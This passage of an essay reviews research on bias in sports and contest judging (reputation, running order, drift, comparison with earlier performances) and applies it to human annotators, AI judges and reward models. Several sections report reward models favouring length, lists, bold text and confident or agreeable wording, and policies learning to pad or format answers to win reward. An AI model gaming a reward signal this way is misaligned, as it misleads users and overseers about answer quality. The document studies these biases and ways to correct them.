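A gymnast who appears fifth might score higher than earlier gymnasts because marks rise over time, whatever the judges expect. According to Sports Illustrated's *a gymnastics critic says the later you perform the better you score* (1984), Scheer and Ansorge found evidence that both appearing later and judges' expectations affect marks. Plessner's *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging* (1999), as summarised in *The name game*, found that expectations affected what gymnastics judges perceived as well as how they evaluated it. So the skating result, in which error detection was unaffected, may not hold in other sports.

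A 2016 study by Waguespack and Salomon, described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, placed sports on a scale from track and field, where officials' opinions play no part, through basketball to figure skating. They found that countries with a long record of success benefit when the result depends on officials' judgment. This fits the formula, but a comparison between sports is weaker evidence than two groups of judges marking the same programme, because a country that keeps winning at skating may simply have better coaches.

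Reputation can also form within a single competition. Figure skating competitions have at least two rounds, and the rules on starting order give judges clues about how each skater did in the first. Courty, in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, used a regression discontinuity design, which compares skaters just above and below a cut-off, whose true quality should be almost the same. Judges relied on the earlier scores despite explicit instructions not to, which made the rankings biased and less efficient. The first round already counts towards the final result, so a judge who lets it influence the second-round marks counts it twice.

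### Memory of an earlier attempt

Judges often watch athletes warm up before scoring them. In *Effects of Prior Processing on Judging Gymnastics*, Ste-Marie (1989) tested whether an error in an earlier attempt affects what a judge sees in the next one. She filmed gymnasts performing each move many times and chose one perfect version and one with a single form error. Twenty-four judges, half with one to three years' experience and half with at least ten, watched 80 clips and said after each whether it contained an error.

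About two minutes later, they judged a second set. Some clips were repeated, some showed a familiar move with the opposite outcome, and some showed new moves. The judges were correct on 79% of the repeated clips, 75% of the new ones and 72% of the changed ones. Only the difference between repeated and changed clips was statistically significant. Each judge saw sixteen clips of each kind, so that difference amounts to about one extra mistake per judge.

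Ste-Marie had expected experience to protect judges, but it didn't. In the first set, the experienced judges caught 77.7% of the errors and the novices 64.5%, but memory influenced both groups to a similar degree. In a further experiment, she warned judges about the effect and changed the procedure, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

In later work that Tran reports, fifteen judges were more likely to see an error that wasn't there if an earlier video had shown the same move performed with an error. The effect was still present a week later, although the judges did not remember seeing the error. Ste-Marie suggested rotating judges between events at competitions that last several days.

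Annotators may face the same problem when they label successive drafts. Someone who rejected a proof because it skipped a case might still see the gap in a corrected version. A developer can avoid this by sending the new draft to a different annotator, which is likely to work better than a warning. Asking annotators to list specific errors is less certain to help, because memory affected how people detected errors in these experiments.

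### Do harder routines earn undeserved marks?

An ambitious routine also suggests a good gymnast. After a judging controversy at the 2004 Olympics, gymnastics split its score in two. One panel scores difficulty, with no upper limit, and another scores execution out of 10. Morgan and Rotthoff (2014) studied the 2009 World Championships and found that gymnasts with harder routines received higher execution marks. They called this difficulty bias.

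*Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2020) repeated the analysis on 1,239 routines from the 2013 World Championships. Better gymnasts probably choose harder routines and perform them more cleanly, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. To allow for this, Rotthoff compared each gymnast's routines on different apparatus, so that general ability cancelled out.

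For women, the relationship remained but was curved. In the fitted equation, execution marks rose by 0.34 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points, as difficulty increased from one standard deviation below average to the average, but by only 0.05 standard deviations from the average to one standard deviation above it. Marks peaked at about 0.7 standard deviations above average difficulty, beyond which harder routines were associated with lower marks. Difficulty was also more strongly associated with execution marks for women from countries with an outstanding record on that apparatus, perhaps because the two kinds of expectation reinforced each other. For men, difficulty had no significant relationship with execution marks.

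But a gymnast's ability varies by apparatus. Someone who is best on the beam will probably attempt her hardest routine and make her fewest mistakes there, and comparing her with herself doesn't remove this effect. Rotthoff acknowledges that the ideal test would assign difficulty at random. It also isn't obvious why judges would reward women but not men for attempting harder routines.

In figure skating, by contrast, harder programmes got about the same average marks for execution as easier ones. Across 107 events between the 2003–04 and 2008–09 seasons, Zitzewitz found that base value and grade of execution were essentially uncorrelated among skaters in the same round. This makes a large bonus for difficulty unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The greater ability of skaters who attempt harder programmes would raise the correlation, as would a judging bonus, but harder jumps also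 lead to more mistakes, which would lower it. These effects could roughly cancel.

Cheng and Gonzalez, in *Technical and Program Component scores frozen together*, do report difficulty bias in skating. In 208 competitions from the 2018–19 season, technical scores predicted marks for presentation and interpretation with an R² of at least 0.889 in every discipline (1 would be perfect prediction). But the data include everyone from beginners to elite skaters. Beginners are worse than Olympic skaters at both jumping and interpreting music, so the two scores would rise together even if every judge were perfect. Zitzewitz's comparison within a round is the better test, although it concerns execution rather than presentation.

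### Why a sensible guess makes a bad label

A judge who follows the formula at the start of this section uses the evidence as well as one person can, but averaging several such judges' marks gives reputation too much weight. Suppose nine judges mark the champion and the newcomer, and each gives expectation a weight of 20%. Averaging leaves the champion's advantage at 0.2 points, because every judge has the same expectation. But nine independent views reduce the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.25/9, so the best weight for expectation falls to about 3%, and the champion's advantage should be only 0.03 points. The panel therefore gives reputation about seven times the weight it should.

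The problem is worse for a reward model because it combines thousands of labels. The developer would do better to collect labels based only on what the annotators saw, because the influence of an answer's source or style is hard to remove from labels that already contain an unknown amount of it. If source or style helps to predict quality, the developer can add that information later, once, with a suitable weight.

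Training the policy then changes how well the signal predicts quality. Long answers may be better on average in the original data because people who know more have more to write. When a policy learns to pad its answers, length stops indicating knowledge, but the reward model still scores longer answers higher. Difficulty in gymnastics is a more robust signal, because a gymnast has to learn a harder vault before attempting it in competition. Rotthoff suggests that academics have an easier option and may add difficult, possibly unnecessary, statistics to impress referees, which a language model can also do very easily.

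### Hiding the source

Unlike a skating federation, an AI developer can hide names from the judges and measure how much the names matter. The developer could randomly split annotators into two groups and show both the same responses, with names visible to only one group, or attach a famous laboratory's name to a response from elsewhere. Any difference between the groups' scores would then be due to the label. *The name game* could not guarantee this because its judges already knew some of the skaters.

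Removing the name from a response leaves its writing style unchanged. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models respond to the styles of particular AI models. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability that the model assigned to a response and compared it with the median for the other nine. A high relative probability means that the response reads more like that model's writing than the others'. They then correlated these relative probabilities with the rewards that five reward models gave to 4,800 responses.

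The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value with the style of some individual language models, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in how it ranked the responses. Part of this could be legitimate, because a capable model's style may go with better answers. Still, hiding names from annotators doesn't guarantee that a reward model's scores won't depend on the source, and neither would hiding them from an AI judge.

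### Length, formatting, jargon and confidence

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared winning and losing responses in 49,865 human choices from Chatbot Arena and 169,927 choices by OpenAI's GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Feature | People: winners | People: losers | GPT-4: winners | GPT-4: losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
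| Contain bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contain a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contain an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |

Better models may also use more bold text, so these figures don't show that bold text itself wins votes. To separate format from content, Zhang and colleagues took responses with a feature such as bold text or a list, removed only that feature, and had preference models choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. Five of six other models chose bold at least 77% of the time.

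Bharadwaj and colleagues also had people judge their rewritten pairs, so the models' choices can be compared with human ones. Besides lists and jargon, the pairs covered length, agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Four reward models and three AI judges chose between the versions, as did three people per pair.

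The preference models scored the exaggerated version higher in more than 60% of cases and differed from the human majority in about 40%. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly disliked features that the reward model rewarded, so the model was not just exaggerating their taste. More likely, some of these features accompanied good answers in its training data, and it kept rewarding them when the rewrite added the feature without improving the answer.

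People may also have disliked the exaggerated versions because artificial rewrites sound odd. For four of the five features, the human judges were online workers recruited through Prolific, and each judged at most three pairs per feature. Experts might react differently to jargon. They can better tell when a technical term adds nothing, but they may also take fluent use of their field's vocabulary as a sign of competence.

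Confident wording is another signal of quality. Fein and colleagues took answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge and added a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should lower the score of a correct answer when it is hedged and raise the score of a wrong one. All five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such rewards would encourage confident wording even when the policy is uncertain.

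A small number of labels can create a bias like this. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the response with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the original data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The rest of the data contained no examples in which the feature lost, so an ordinary dataset should be harder to bias. Still, the result suggests that a few annotators who strongly prefer lists could influence a reward model if the other labels provide little evidence about lists.

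Policies trained on the biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The bias grew with further rounds in which the policy wrote new responses and the reward model scored them, because each round gave the policy more feedback on which features scored highly. Tripling the amount of data in a single batch hardly increased the bias.

### Attempts to remove the signals

Developers already try to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. Correct solutions averaged 171 words, wrong ones 184, and padded versions of the correct ones 477. An older reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose a short wrong solution over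 a correct one when the correct one was padded.

Bharadwaj and colleagues saw something similar when they trained reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always marked as worse. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But for lists, where the models' choices had already been close to people's, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

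Deleting the affected data can also make a reward model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues discarded every pair in which a response contained bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their data, and accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points across the four categories of RewardBench. They got better results by training a reward model with two outputs, one trained to track formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, and using only the second. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy in any category.

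Fein and colleagues change the reward model after training instead. A reward model represents each response as a long vector of numbers, h, before it calculates the reward. To find the direction that represents hedging, they average the vectors for hedged answers, subtract the average for direct ones and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they then replace h with

h − α(p · h)p

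With α at 1, this removes the entire component of h along p. The method reduced the penalties for hedging and length, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell by at most 0.8 points from 70.1%.

Removing a reward model's confidence directions completely isn't always best, because confidence can be informative. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the level a reward model preferred correlated with whether the model got the question right. For one model, complete removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, which started at 0.35, complete removal cut it to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. The second model had apparently learned to prefer confidence mostly where it was justified.

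Agreement with the user was harder to separate from quality. The reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Removing a single direction could not reduce this preference without side effects, such as making the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right.

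## Position in the running order and drift over time

A mark can also depend on when the judge gives it. Researchers have reported three such effects, which are easy to confuse because each can raise later marks. A late advantage means that a competitor scores better than an equally good one who performed earlier in the same competition. Early caution means that judges avoid very high and very low marks until they have seen more of the field, which hurts good early performances and helps poor ones. Rising leniency means that a judge becomes more generous over weeks or years. All three are separate from any effect of how good the preceding performance was.

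### Do later competitors score higher?

Many competitions put the favourites last, so a late competitor's high score may be deserved. The best evidence of bias from the running order therefore comes from competitions that draw the starting order by lot.

Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that marks rose with position in the running order in the Eurovision Song Contest and at the World and European figure skating championships. The rise was much the same whether Eurovision juries marked all the acts at the end or each act straight after its song, so it probably didn't come from juries forgetting the early acts. A Telegraph article quoted by Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, gives the first act a 6% chance of winning between 1957 and 2003 and the last act 13%. If those are plain win rates, they amount to about three and six victories in 47 contests, a difference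 that could easily be luck. The trend in the marks is better evidence because it uses every act.

In figure skating, the draw sets the starting order only for the first round. Skaters with better first-round scores then skate later in the second, so a lucky draw can help a skater in both rounds. Suppose two skaters are equally good, each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and skating later adds 0.2. The one who draws the later start will lead after the first round, and so skate later in the second, 56% of the time. This gains her another 0.02 on average. That average is small, but whoever leads after the first round gets the full 0.2 in the second, even if she leads only by luck. Bruine de Bruin repeated the analysis on a larger dataset in 2006 and found that skaters drawn late in the first round scored better in both rounds. Judges' reliance on first-round scores, which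 Courty measured, may have contributed to the second-round advantage.

Slate (2012) proposed drawing the order for the first round and reversing it for the second. If each later place is worth the same number of points in both rounds, the reversal exactly cancels the advantage of skating later. With ten skaters, for example, everyone's two positions add up to eleven.

The evidence from gymnastics is mixed. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) analysed 862 men's and 572 women's routines from finals on individual apparatus at 18 major championships. Each final normally has eight gymnasts, and organisers draw the order by lot. For women, each later place raised the execution score by an average of 0.044 standard deviations of scores across gymnasts, or 0.01 to 0.03 points. The last of eight women therefore gained about 0.3 standard deviations over the first.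 For men, the estimate was 0.006 standard deviations per place, indistinguishable from zero. Order had no effect on difficulty scores, so later gymnasts weren't attempting harder routines.

Hundredths of a point can decide a medal. Catalina Ponor and Aly Raisman tied on the beam at the 2012 Olympics, and Raisman won the bronze because her execution score was higher. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last.

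Joustra and colleagues suggest that women's routines leave more room for bias because judges can deduct for artistry on beam and floor. They also point out that later gymnasts know what score they have to beat, and women may respond to this better than men. In that case the later routines would be better, and their higher scores would not be evidence of bias. Drawing the order by lot rules out differences in ability but not differences in effort or nerves.

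The difference between the men's and women's estimates may be due to chance. It is 0.038, with a standard error of about 0.023, and a difference that large would appear about one time in ten if order mattered equally for both. An effect of 0.02 or 0.03 per place would be compatible with both results. A bachelor's thesis by Helder (2023), *Imperfections in a sport striving for perfection?*, found no order effect in women's finals. In men's finals, *Start order and medal outcomes* (2026) found a significant link between order and medals only on the pommel horse, where 47% of gymnasts in the second half of the order won a medal, compared with 27% in the first half. With six apparatus to test, the chance of at least one such result is about one in four even if order had no effect. But fewer than a hundred pommel horse routines are too few to detect an effect as small as the one Joustra and colleagues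 estimate.

Rotthoff (2015), *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, found that scores rose through the competition at the 2009 World Championships, where the main disadvantage was competing in the first session of the day. The null result in the title concerns the influence of the preceding gymnast. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* found that the rise at the 2013 championships disappeared once the analysis allowed for the difficulty of each routine. Allowing for difficulty should have changed little if position were unrelated to ability, so gymnasts with harder routines probably tended to perform later, by chance or because coaches had some influence over the order. Rotthoff describes the order as random, but Joustra and colleagues argue that coaches could still place their gymnasts strategically in the qualifying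 rounds he used.

Zitzewitz reports that figure skaters drawn late in the opening round gained no more than others from having a compatriot on the panel. This result doesn't show whether late skaters scored higher for reasons unrelated to nationality.

A small late advantage would explain most of these findings. It would be hard to detect in a final of eight gymnasts and easier in a field of 24 skaters, because an effect of fixed size per place would make the gap between first and last about three times as large. But Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the expert judges on *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish they tasted in blind tests, so we can't assume the direction of the effect in a new setting.

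### Why judges are cautious at the start

A judge who has to mark each performance immediately has a good reason to avoid giving top marks early. If the first gymnast gets a perfect 10, the judge can't score a better one higher. In a random order of eight, the first gymnast has only a one in eight chance of being the best, so Rotthoff considers it efficient for judges to save their top marks.

Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, offer a broader explanation called calibration. A judge has to convert an impression, S, into a mark on the available scale, and one way to do so is by its place in the range of performances:

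place in range = (S − worst) / (best − worst)

At the start of a competition, the judge doesn't yet know how good or bad the later performances will be. Suppose the available marks are good, average and poor. A judge who calls the first performance good may later see a far better one and have to give it the same mark. Calling the first one average leaves room to mark later ones higher or lower. The account therefore predicts that early marks will be too low for good performances and too high for poor ones. In an elite final, where nearly everyone is good, this would look like an advantage for those who perform late.

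If judges are cautious because they don't know the range of performances, showing it to them in advance should help. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015) tested this on handball coaches in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*. Each coach marked 20 videos of 11- and 12-year-olds from a talent trial, shown in a new random order, on a scale from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). Some coaches watched a dribbling course and others a short gymnastics routine. About half of each group first saw the two best and two worst performances from an earlier trial. The researchers counted how often the coaches gave a 1.0 or a 5.0.

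| Task | Saw the range first | Extreme marks, videos 1–10 | Extreme marks, videos 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dribbling | Yes | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Dribbling | No | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Gymnastics | Yes | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Gymnastics | No | 3.8% | 6.9% |

Coaches who hadn't seen the range gave few extreme marks in the first ten videos, while those who had seen it gave them about equally often throughout. Calibration predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The 1.3% is two marks out of 150, and the whole experiment had only 73 extreme marks. For gymnastics, the shortage in the first ten videos wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06), and it disappeared when Fasold and colleagues also counted the second-best and second-worst grades. The tests also treated every mark as independent, although each coach gave twenty.

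Experience doesn't seem to remove the caution. Fasold and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it among highly experienced oral examiners and among football referees, who give few yellow cards early in a match. Waiting until the end to give marks prevented the caution in a short series of oral examinations. But Bruine de Bruin found that marks at Eurovision rose through the running order even when juries waited until the end, so caution probably isn't the whole explanation there.

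### Marks that rise with experience

A judge may also become more generous over a career. O'Connor and Cheema (2018), in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, studied the American television contest *Dancing with the Stars*, which had the same three main judges for 20 seasons. According to the University of Virginia's *From Amazon to 'Dancing with the Stars,' Judges' Ratings Rise Over Time*, the study covered 5,511 marks, and each judge's average rose from season to season. Better dancing could also have raised the marks, so the researchers allowed for the experience of the professional dancers. Guest judges' marks showed no upward trend. This supports the idea that the regular judges had changed, but the guests gave far fewer marks, so a modest trend among them would be hard to detect.

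Across 1,854 courses over ten years at a large American university, average grades also tended to rise when professors taught the same course repeatedly. This is weaker evidence, because professors may teach a course better with practice. To rule out real improvement, O'Connor and Cheema had people rate short stories in random order over two weeks. Later stories were no better on average, but they received higher ratings.

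The participants also said that judging was getting easier, and a statistical analysis linked this to the higher ratings. O'Connor and Cheema argue that people mistake the growing ease of judging for quality in the work. The participants insisted that they had not become more generous, so asking annotators whether their standards have changed is unlikely to reveal this drift.

### First or second on the screen

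*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used comparisons between two responses presented in random order. People chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. Three AI judges all chose it significantly more often than chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so over 60% of the time. People did not favour either position overall, but their figure would also be 50% if half of them favoured whichever response came first and half favoured whichever came second.

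AI judges differ in which position they favour. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, they favoured the first response in every language and on every criterion. When judging the relevance of a pair shown in both orders, they picked whichever response came first both times in 17.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 2.9%. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI labellers leaned towards the second response. They agreed with people's choices 63.0% of the time when the preferred response came first and 69.3% when it came second. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social judgment, 12 of 15 models were close to balanced between the two positions and three favoured the second.

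The size of the position effect varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which AI models chose between two texts. The first text won anywhere from 11% to 92% of the time, and in the median run, position decided the choice for 40% of items. When the same model ran the same comparison twice on the same day, the first text won 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. A developer therefore can't measure the position bias once and subtract it from every later label.

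Swapping the order works without knowing the lean. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference for the first position adds a constant c to the log-odds:

log-odds of choosing the first response = r(first) − r(second) + c

If the judge sees the pair again in reverse order, the position bias c favours the other response, and averaging the two log-odds cancels it. The correction is less exact when the judge gives only a verdict, but the developer can keep verdicts that favour the same response in both orders and count the rest as ties. Either method doubles the number of judgments. With human annotators, a different person should see the reversed pair, because the first will probably remember their choice.

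Showing each pair once in random order takes fewer judgments than showing it in both orders. Random order keeps position from favoring either response on average, but it makes the measured preference weaker. Suppose position decides 40% of a judge's choices, and response A wins 70% of the rest. With random order, A wins half of the choices that position decides, so its overall win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns 70% into a reward gap of 0.85 and 62% into a gap of only 0.49. A is still ahead, but the developer needs more labels to be sure of it. A fixed order is worse, because if the newer model's response always came first, the reward model could learn to reward whatever distinguishes that model's writing.

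Standard reward models score one response at a time, so they have no first and second slot, but position within a text still affects their scores. Fein and colleagues found shifts of 2% to 28% across five reward models depending on where an answer stood among the options in a single text. Swapping two responses doesn't correct this effect. They reduced it by removing the direction that represents position, the same method they used for hedging and length.

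### Do annotators drift?

Recent datasets show that annotators' labels change over time, but not always in the direction that O'Connor and Cheema found. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also produced longer runs of identical labels as the work went on, possibly because they were paying less attention. The students worked faster over time, but most of the speed-up came before agreement fell, so it didn't explain the decline.

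The time between the students' labels predicted agreement much better. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, agreement was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework made the students spread later batches over more days. The instructions called for independent work, but students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been sitting together, so some of the 0.98 agreement could come from talking.

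Individual annotators can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each labelled 200 images in sequence. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The study selected such workers to simulate drift, so it doesn't show how common they are. Lapses were also visible because the images had correct answers, whereas a lapse in preference labelling would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

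*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) covers a more subjective task, in which two annotators marked whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days but was flat within each batch, so a check within a single session would have missed the change. The study also repeated 80 items without telling the annotators, and one gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67.

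None of these studies measured fatigue in people choosing between chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. With timestamps and annotator identities, researchers could check whether a person's ratings rise over a month, but they would need the missing records to distinguish fatigue from growing generosity.

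### When random order helps and when it doesn't

If annotators rate responses in random order, drift becomes noise. Suppose someone's ratings rise steadily by half a point over a batch. A response's place in the batch then adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5/√12, or about 0.14 points. If the annotator's ordinary noise is 0.5 points, the total rises only to 0.52. Random order also makes early caution fairly harmless, because it pulls good and bad responses towards the middle without favouring any source. Early caution matters more when each online worker rates only ten responses, since nearly every rating then comes from the cautious period. Showing annotators a few excellent and terrible responses first, as Fasold and colleagues did with the coaches, would be an easy precaution.

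Randomizing the order within each batch can't correct for drift between batches collected at different times. Suppose annotators become more generous by 0.02 points a week on a five-point scale, and a developer collects ratings for one version of a model in January and for the next version 26 weeks later, in July. The new version's ratings will be about half a point higher for responses of the same quality, even if the developer shuffled each batch, because the July batch contained no responses from the old version. A reward model fitted to both batches by regression may then learn to reward any habit that is more common in the new version, such as using more headings.

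The developer can measure the change by mixing some of the January responses into the July batch, in random order and without identifying them. Any average change in their ratings is drift, which the developer can subtract from the July ratings. If two ratings of the same response typically differ by about a point, the standard error of the drift estimate would be 0.1 points with 100 repeated responses and 0.05 with 400. AI judges need the same check whenever the developer changes the judging model.

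Drift could also go the other way, because better models change the range that annotators have in mind. Suppose an old response is worth 6 on some underlying scale, and the responses annotators have seen range from 2 to 8. The calibration formula puts it two-thirds of the way up that range. Once annotators have seen responses worth 10, it is only halfway up, so its rating should fall even if nobody has become stricter.

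Comparing an old and a new response directly avoids both problems, because annotators judge the two by the same standards. But annotators' tastes can change too. If tired annotators rely more on length, they will favour longer responses in the pairs they see late in the day. Shuffling the pairs spreads this preference evenly over the dataset, and the reward model learns it as part of the average taste. To reduce it, the developer would have to limit session length, or use timestamps to find when the preference appears and discard the labels from those periods.

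## Scores that depend on what came before or was expected

A judge may mark a performance partly on how far it lies from something else, such as the performance before it. Economists and psychologists call this reference dependence. A simple version is

mark = quality + c × (quality − comparison point)

If c is positive, the judge exaggerates the difference from the comparison point, an effect psychologists call contrast. If c is 0.1, for example, a dive worth 7.0 gets 7.2 after one worth 5.0 and 6.8 after one worth 9.0. If c is negative, the judge moves the mark towards the comparison point, an effect called assimilation. If c is 0, the comparison point has no effect.

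The most obvious comparison point in sport is the previous performance, but judges may also know a competitor's standing after an earlier round or have an expectation based on reputation. In gymnastics, the rules make the top of the scale a comparison point, because execution judges start from 10 and subtract for errors.

A judge's expectations can change the performance as well as the score. In Haar's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (2004), people examined virtual students on a computer and asked harder questions when they expected a student to do well, especially early in the exam. Unlike a skating judge, an annotator who writes the prompts for a chatbot can make the task harder, so a model with a good reputation may face harder questions.

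### The previous performance

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found assimilation in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics, meaning that a gymnast scored better when the previous gymnast's routine was good than when it was poor. They argue that whether a score moves towards or away from the previous one depends on what the judge looks for. According to Mussweiler, in *'Everything is relative'*, someone who looks for similarities between two people finds evidence of them, which moves the judgment towards the comparison, while looking for differences moves it away.

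Experiments support this account. Damisch and colleagues varied how alike two gymnasts seemed, for example by changing their apparent nationalities. They found assimilation when the gymnasts seemed alike and contrast when they seemed different. Haar had people grade two exam candidates after an unrelated task that got them to look for either similarities or differences. Looking for similarities made assimilation more likely and looking for differences made contrast more likely, but assimilation was stronger overall.

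Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, reported the opposite result for the finals of the 2012 and 2016 Games. Eight pairs compete in each event, 11 judges mark every dive, and a computer draws the diving order, which stays the same in every round. Across all rounds, marks correlated positively with the marks for the previous dive, by up to 0.29. But dives get harder and marks fall as an event goes on, which alone would produce a positive correlation. Within rounds, the correlation was negative in six of the eight events (−0.19 to −0.36) and zero in the other two.

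Kramer suggests that judges of synchronised diving look for differences between the two divers, and that this habit carries over to comparisons between pairs. But Kramer had predicted assimilation, partly because the divers in a pair try to be identical, which could make judges look for similarities. Since this kind of explanation can fit either result, testing it requires an independent measure of what the judges were looking for.

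Some negative correlation would appear even if the judges ignored the previous dive. The pair that follows the best of eight must be one of the other seven, whose average score is lower. Shuffling eight fixed scores at random gives an average correlation of about −0.14 between neighbours. The average across the eight events is −0.21, so only −0.07 is left for contrast to explain, with a standard error of about 0.05. More judges or rounds wouldn't reduce that error much, because the same pair always follows the same rival.

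The gymnastics result has a different weakness, because the gymnasts in the 2004 data did not compete in random order. Joustra and colleagues point this out, and Damisch and colleagues acknowledge it. If coaches send their best gymnasts last, good routines will follow other good routines even if the judges are unbiased. Joustra and colleagues used 1,254 routines from finals in which the order was drawn by lot. When the previous gymnast's execution score was one standard deviation higher, the next score was 0.013 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.028. An effect larger than about 0.07 in either direction is therefore unlikely. They standardised the scores over several finals together, typically about 64 routines, so random order alone would produce an effect of only about −0.02.

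Gymnastics also changed its scoring after 2004, and the old marks may have left judges more room to compare gymnasts with one another. The experiments are better evidence than the Olympic data that the previous performance can influence judges, but the drawn finals suggest that the average effect in modern gymnastics is very small.

Studies of essay marking disagree too. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes early experiments that found a contrast effect, in which students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. Most of the raters in such experiments were untrained and marked few essays. The paper's own analysis found assimilation instead. A developer who hires expert annotators therefore can't assume that their scores will show contrast.

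### Does a good performance make a poor one seem due?

*The Behavior of Judges under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Liu, 2021) proposes another reason for negative correlation. A judge who has just seen several good performances may wrongly believe that a poor one is due, and mark the next one down. Liu tested this on 2019 championships in synchronised swimming and hip hop dance, where the starting order was random.

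In swimming, the estimated effect of the previous mark ranged from −0.17 to +0.51, depending on which other influences the analysis controlled for. Liu relies more on a test of whether a judge's marks tend to rise after earlier falls. The estimates were strongly negative in both competitions. But an unusually high mark tends to create a rise followed by a fall whatever the judge believes, because the next mark is likely to be closer to average. If each mark is unrelated to the others, the expected coefficients for the last four changes in the marks are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. Liu's estimates for individual dance judges are almost identical to these.

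| Earlier change in the judge's marks | Liu's estimate | Expected if marks are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Second most recent | −0.61 | −0.60 |
| Third most recent | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Fourth most recent | −0.21 | −0.20 |

The dance results are therefore what we would expect from judges who ignore earlier performances. Liu also acknowledges that the data can't fully separate the gambler's fallacy from ordinary contrast effects.

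### Standing after an earlier round

In *Interim Rank Biases of Subjective Performance Evaluation in Contests*, Mitsuhashi and Min (2017) examined whether a skater's position after the short programme affects the marks for the free programme. They expected judges to assume that skaters do worse when they have little chance of moving up or when a rival is close behind, and to mark them down accordingly. Their data covered 884 free programmes from major competitions between 2006 and 2013, by skaters ranked second to ninth after the short programme.

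A skater's total for presentation and the other programme components fell by 0.07 points for each point by which they trailed the skater ranked just above, and rose by 0.12 points for each point by which they led the skater ranked just below. The average total was 60 and neighbouring skaters were typically about two points apart, so each effect usually changed the total by less than a quarter of a point.

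The skaters may really have performed differently. Each additional point of lead also predicted a technical score 0.25 higher, and Mitsuhashi and Min accept that both skaters and judges may respond to the standings. Skaters with large leads may also be better skaters. Courty's comparison of skaters on either side of a cut-off is stronger evidence that first-round results affect judges.

### Loss aversion is a separate claim

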